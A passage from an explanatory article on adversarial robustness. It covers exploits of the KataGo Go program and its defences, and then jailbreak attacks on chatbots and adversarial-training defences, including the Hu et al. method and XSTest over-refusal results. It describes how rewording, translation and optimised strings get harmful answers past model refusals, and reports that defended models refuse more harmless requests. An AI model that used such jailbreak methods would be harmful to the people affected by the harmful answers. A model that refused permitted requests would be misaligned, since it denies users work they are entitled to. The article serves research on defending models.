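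The December 2023 network had received over three times as much of this adversarial training, but Tseng and colleagues found two new ways to beat it. One used another ring, and the other, the "gift attack", came from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to form rings. In the gift attack, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones in a position where KataGo would then need to capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's network receives a list of the moves this rule forbids, and the gift would have been pointless even without the rule. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above about 1,000 visits.

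In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training data. Against the May 2024 network, the ring adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. A third adversary, which builds a larger ring, then won 56% of games against the same network at 65,536 visits, about a thousand times the search the network needs to play at a superhuman level.

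This adversary started from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network. Its additional training took 293 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor), or 0.7% of the 41,511 GPU-days used to train the network it beat. The human expert also used the larger-ring attack to beat the December 2023 network with 4,096 visits, on the third attempt.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Iterated adversarial training repeats this cycle deliberately. In each round, the defender trains until it beats the latest adversary, and the adversary then trains against a frozen copy of the new defender. Tseng and colleagues completed nine rounds, starting from KataGo's 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. The defender played 18% of its training games against the adversary and, to preserve its normal strength, played the rest against itself.

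The final defender lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. The ninth adversary, trained against this final version, won 42% of games when the defender used 65,536 visits, although it had never trained against a defender using more than 512.

To simulate an outside attacker, who would not have the intermediate versions of the program, the researchers trained two more adversaries against the final defender alone. The first used under 5% of the defender's compute and won 81% of games at 512 visits. Both found new kinds of ring, but they won only 4–5% of games at 4,096 visits and stopped improving with further training. So the nine rounds made the program harder to exploit when it searches more.

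An adversary that stops improving is weak evidence that no better attack exists. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visit counts. The adversaries of rounds five, six and eight also did badly against the defenders of their own rounds, but the ninth adversary later beat all three defenders. Those defenders had seemed robust because the earlier searches were poor, just as some images resist PGD but not a stronger attack.

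The defence made the program slightly weaker in normal play. At 4,096 visits, the undefended 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final defender.

### A different type of network

The networks in KataGo and similar programs were convolutional, so they combined information from small neighbourhoods of the board, layer by layer. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe that fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this idea with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained it from scratch through self-play until it reached the level of a strong professional.

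After further training, a ring adversary won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits. The adversary's share of compute in the table is so high because the transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training. The original cyclic adversary, which had trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits.

The researchers also built a ring position, on an 11 by 11 board, in which Black was winning. The transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White correctly fell to 2%. Black was winning in both positions, so this pair is close to an ordinary adversarial example.

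Convolution cannot be the only cause of the weakness, though a much deeper transformer might avoid it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines convolution with a transformer and reports a higher win rate against four KataGo models, 60.9% compared with 53.6%. Tseng and colleagues describe this hybrid as more robust on a set of cyclic positions but still vulnerable.

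### Defences that do not generalise

Apart from the gift attack, every successful adversary against these defences used a ring. The rings differed in size, location and the shape of the group inside. These differences hardly matter to a person, because the defender can usually capture the inner group before losing the ring. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning this general defence. Each defender learned enough from examples to beat nearly all the earlier adversaries, but often lost to a slightly different ring.

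The researchers suspect that self-play causes the network to misjudge rings. An opponent with the same weakness never exploits it, so training does little to correct it. They did not test this idea.

The networks may also have seen too few rings. A KataGo developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the work, doubted that the particular variant an adversary finds means much. Rings can differ in many ways that affect the fighting, and once one variant wins, training puts little pressure on the adversary to find another. Each round may therefore teach the defender only a small part of what it needs. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might give a full defence.

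Training the adversaries that find those attacks took 5,114 GPU-days over the nine rounds, while training the defenders took only 282. Attacks also take up most of the compute in adversarial training of image classifiers, but there the program computes new perturbations after every weight update, whereas the Go defender trained against only nine frozen adversaries.

These results cover networks up to May 2024. KataGo's training log lists larger networks up to April 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports a later release based on transformers. Greater strength may not have made them safer, since in the experiments with the vision transformer, the network became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it grew stronger. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview with KataGo's creator, still lists circular groups among the things that Go programs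 struggle with.

### Two sources of error in language models

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer anyway. Adversarial training requires an image classifier to give the same answer to every input near a given one, whereas a chatbot should not give a harmful answer to any input at all.

An attack cannot change a word by a tiny amount, so one common method, continuous adversarial training, changes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each piece of text inside the model. The attack shifts these numbers to make a harmful answer more likely, and the model learns to refuse anyway.

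Models trained this way can resist optimised attack strings but still answer a harmful request that someone has reworded or translated. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, explain this by separating two sources of error. Ideally, training would minimise *R*(θ), the same average worst-case loss as for images, except that each input is a natural prompt paired with a harmful response, and the attack changes the embeddings. As with images, real training only approximates this. It uses a finite set of prompts, which causes a coverage error, and the worst change an attack can find rather than the worst possible one, which causes a search error.

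Hu and colleagues argue that earlier work focused on the search and neglected coverage. Coverage is especially difficult for language because people can phrase a request in many ways and because robust learning can require far more examples than ordinary learning.

### A bound on the coverage error

Their remedy is to use a generator that produces many different prompts for each harmful response. Let *R*ᵍ be the same average loss, but over generated prompts instead of natural ones. They prove that the two averages are close if the generator is accurate:

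$$|R(\theta) - R_g(\theta)| \le 2M\eta$$

*M* is the largest absolute value the loss can have. The generator's error η is the average total variation distance between the distributions of generated and natural prompts for the same response. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

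The proof takes one response at a time. To turn the natural distribution of prompts into the generated one, we move a share of the probability equal to the distance between them. Because the loss lies between −*M* and *M*, this changes the average loss by at most 2*M* times that share. Averaging over all responses gives the bound. With *M* = 5 and η = 0.1, the two averages differ by at most 1.

This guarantee is limited. Two averages of a loss between −*M* and *M* can never differ by more than 2*M*, so the bound is useful only if η is well below 1. Hu and colleagues do not measure η, and small errors add up quickly over a long text. If a prompt involves 50 independent choices between two words, and the generator picks the first word 60% of the time where people pick it 50% of the time, the distance is already about 0.5.

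The theorem also concerns everything the generator might produce, whereas the experiments used a small, selected sample. The theorem helps motivate the method, but evidence that the method works has to come from the experiments.

### Training on generated prompts

Hu and colleagues call their method distributional adversarial training. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. They kept the 16 prompts most effective against the model they wanted to defend, then applied continuous adversarial training to those prompts. An extra term in the loss kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones.

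They tested the defended models on 100 harmful behaviours from a different benchmark, using five kinds of attack, including optimised strings, automatic rewording, random changes to the text, and prompts from the diffusion model. An attack succeeded on a behaviour if any of its attempts produced a harmful answer. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The last column gives the share of behaviours on which at least one of the five attacks succeeded.

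| Training | Diffusion prompts | Random changes | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Changed embeddings only | 88% | 0% | 88% |
| Generated prompts only | 23% | 88% | 88% |
| Both | 32% | 0% | 36% |

This is good evidence that the two errors are separate. Each half of the method left the model open to some attack on 88% of behaviours, but different attacks succeeded against each. On Qwen2.5 14B, a larger model, the combined method reduced the rate in the last column to 18%, compared with 93% for continuous adversarial training alone. With an earlier method that also trains on optimised strings, the rate was 77% on the first model and 75% on the second.

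However, the comparison favours the new method because the strongest test attack uses the same kind of generator as the training. The success rates of the other four attacks only give bounds on how many behaviours at least one of them broke. On Llama, this number was between 13 and 17 with continuous adversarial training alone and between 8 and 18 with the combined method, so there is no clear improvement. On Qwen, it fell from at least 14 to at most 8, which suggests that some of the benefit carries over to these attacks. None of the five attacks specifically tests translation, one of the weaknesses that motivated the method.

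Both the number and the choice of training prompts mattered. Increasing the number of generated prompts per behaviour from one to 16 reduced the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. Training on the 16 least effective prompts instead resulted in a 61% success rate, higher than with a single effective prompt.

### The cost in usefulness

Defended models also refuse more harmless requests. XSTest measures the share of questions a model helps with when the questions resemble harmful ones but are safe to answer. Llama's score fell from 66.0% to 46.4%, the same as with continuous adversarial training alone. Qwen's fell from 74.8% to 46.4%, compared with 54.4% with continuous adversarial training alone.

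Scores on general-knowledge tests fell much less. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama's score hardly changed and Qwen's fell from 78.9% to 77.3%. Qwen's score on a set of easy science questions fell more, from 86.2% to 81.6%.

### Attackers trained together with the defender

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacking language model and a defending one together, which resembles the approach used in Go. The defence reduced the success rates of two automatic methods that write readable jailbreaks from 45.0% to 7.2% and from 48.8% to 10.0%. Optimised strings, which were not its main target, still succeeded 25.3% of the time, down from 61.6%. The attacker from the joint training succeeded on 11.3% of requests. None of these four attacks involved training a new adversary against the finished defender, which was the most revealing test in Go.

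Papers count attempts differently, so their success rates are hard to compare. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) reports an average over five attempts with each prompt. For some attacks, Hu and colleagues make 1,000 attempts and count the attack as successful if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the first method would give a success rate of about 0.1% and the second about 63%.

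### Differences from image classifiers

The coverage problem in image classifiers applies fairly well to language models. A reworded request is a little like the rescaled digits in the blind-spot attack, because people see the same content but the training did not include that form of it. However, a reworded request can make the model fail without any further perturbation, so it is not strictly an uncovered input. More varied training data could help with both problems.

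The idea of a small, harmless change applies less well to Go and language than to images. Researchers choose an image budget so that the correct label should stay the same for every change within it. In Go, one stone can change who is winning, and a few words can turn a harmless request into a harmful one. Training a model to treat similar inputs alike can therefore cause new mistakes, and some of the refusals on XSTest may be such mistakes. Hu and colleagues also set no meaningful limit on the size of changes to the embeddings. They used a radius of ten million and limited the attack only by its number of steps, so their experiments provide no realistic budget within which anyone could certify the model.

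The scores also measure different things. Robust accuracy is usually measured with a new perturbation for each image, whereas a single fixed adversary achieved the 56% win rate against the May 2024 network and can play the same kind of game repeatedly. The defender can search longer, which an ordinary image classifier can't do, but sixteen times as many visits reduced that adversary's win rate only from 75% to 56%.
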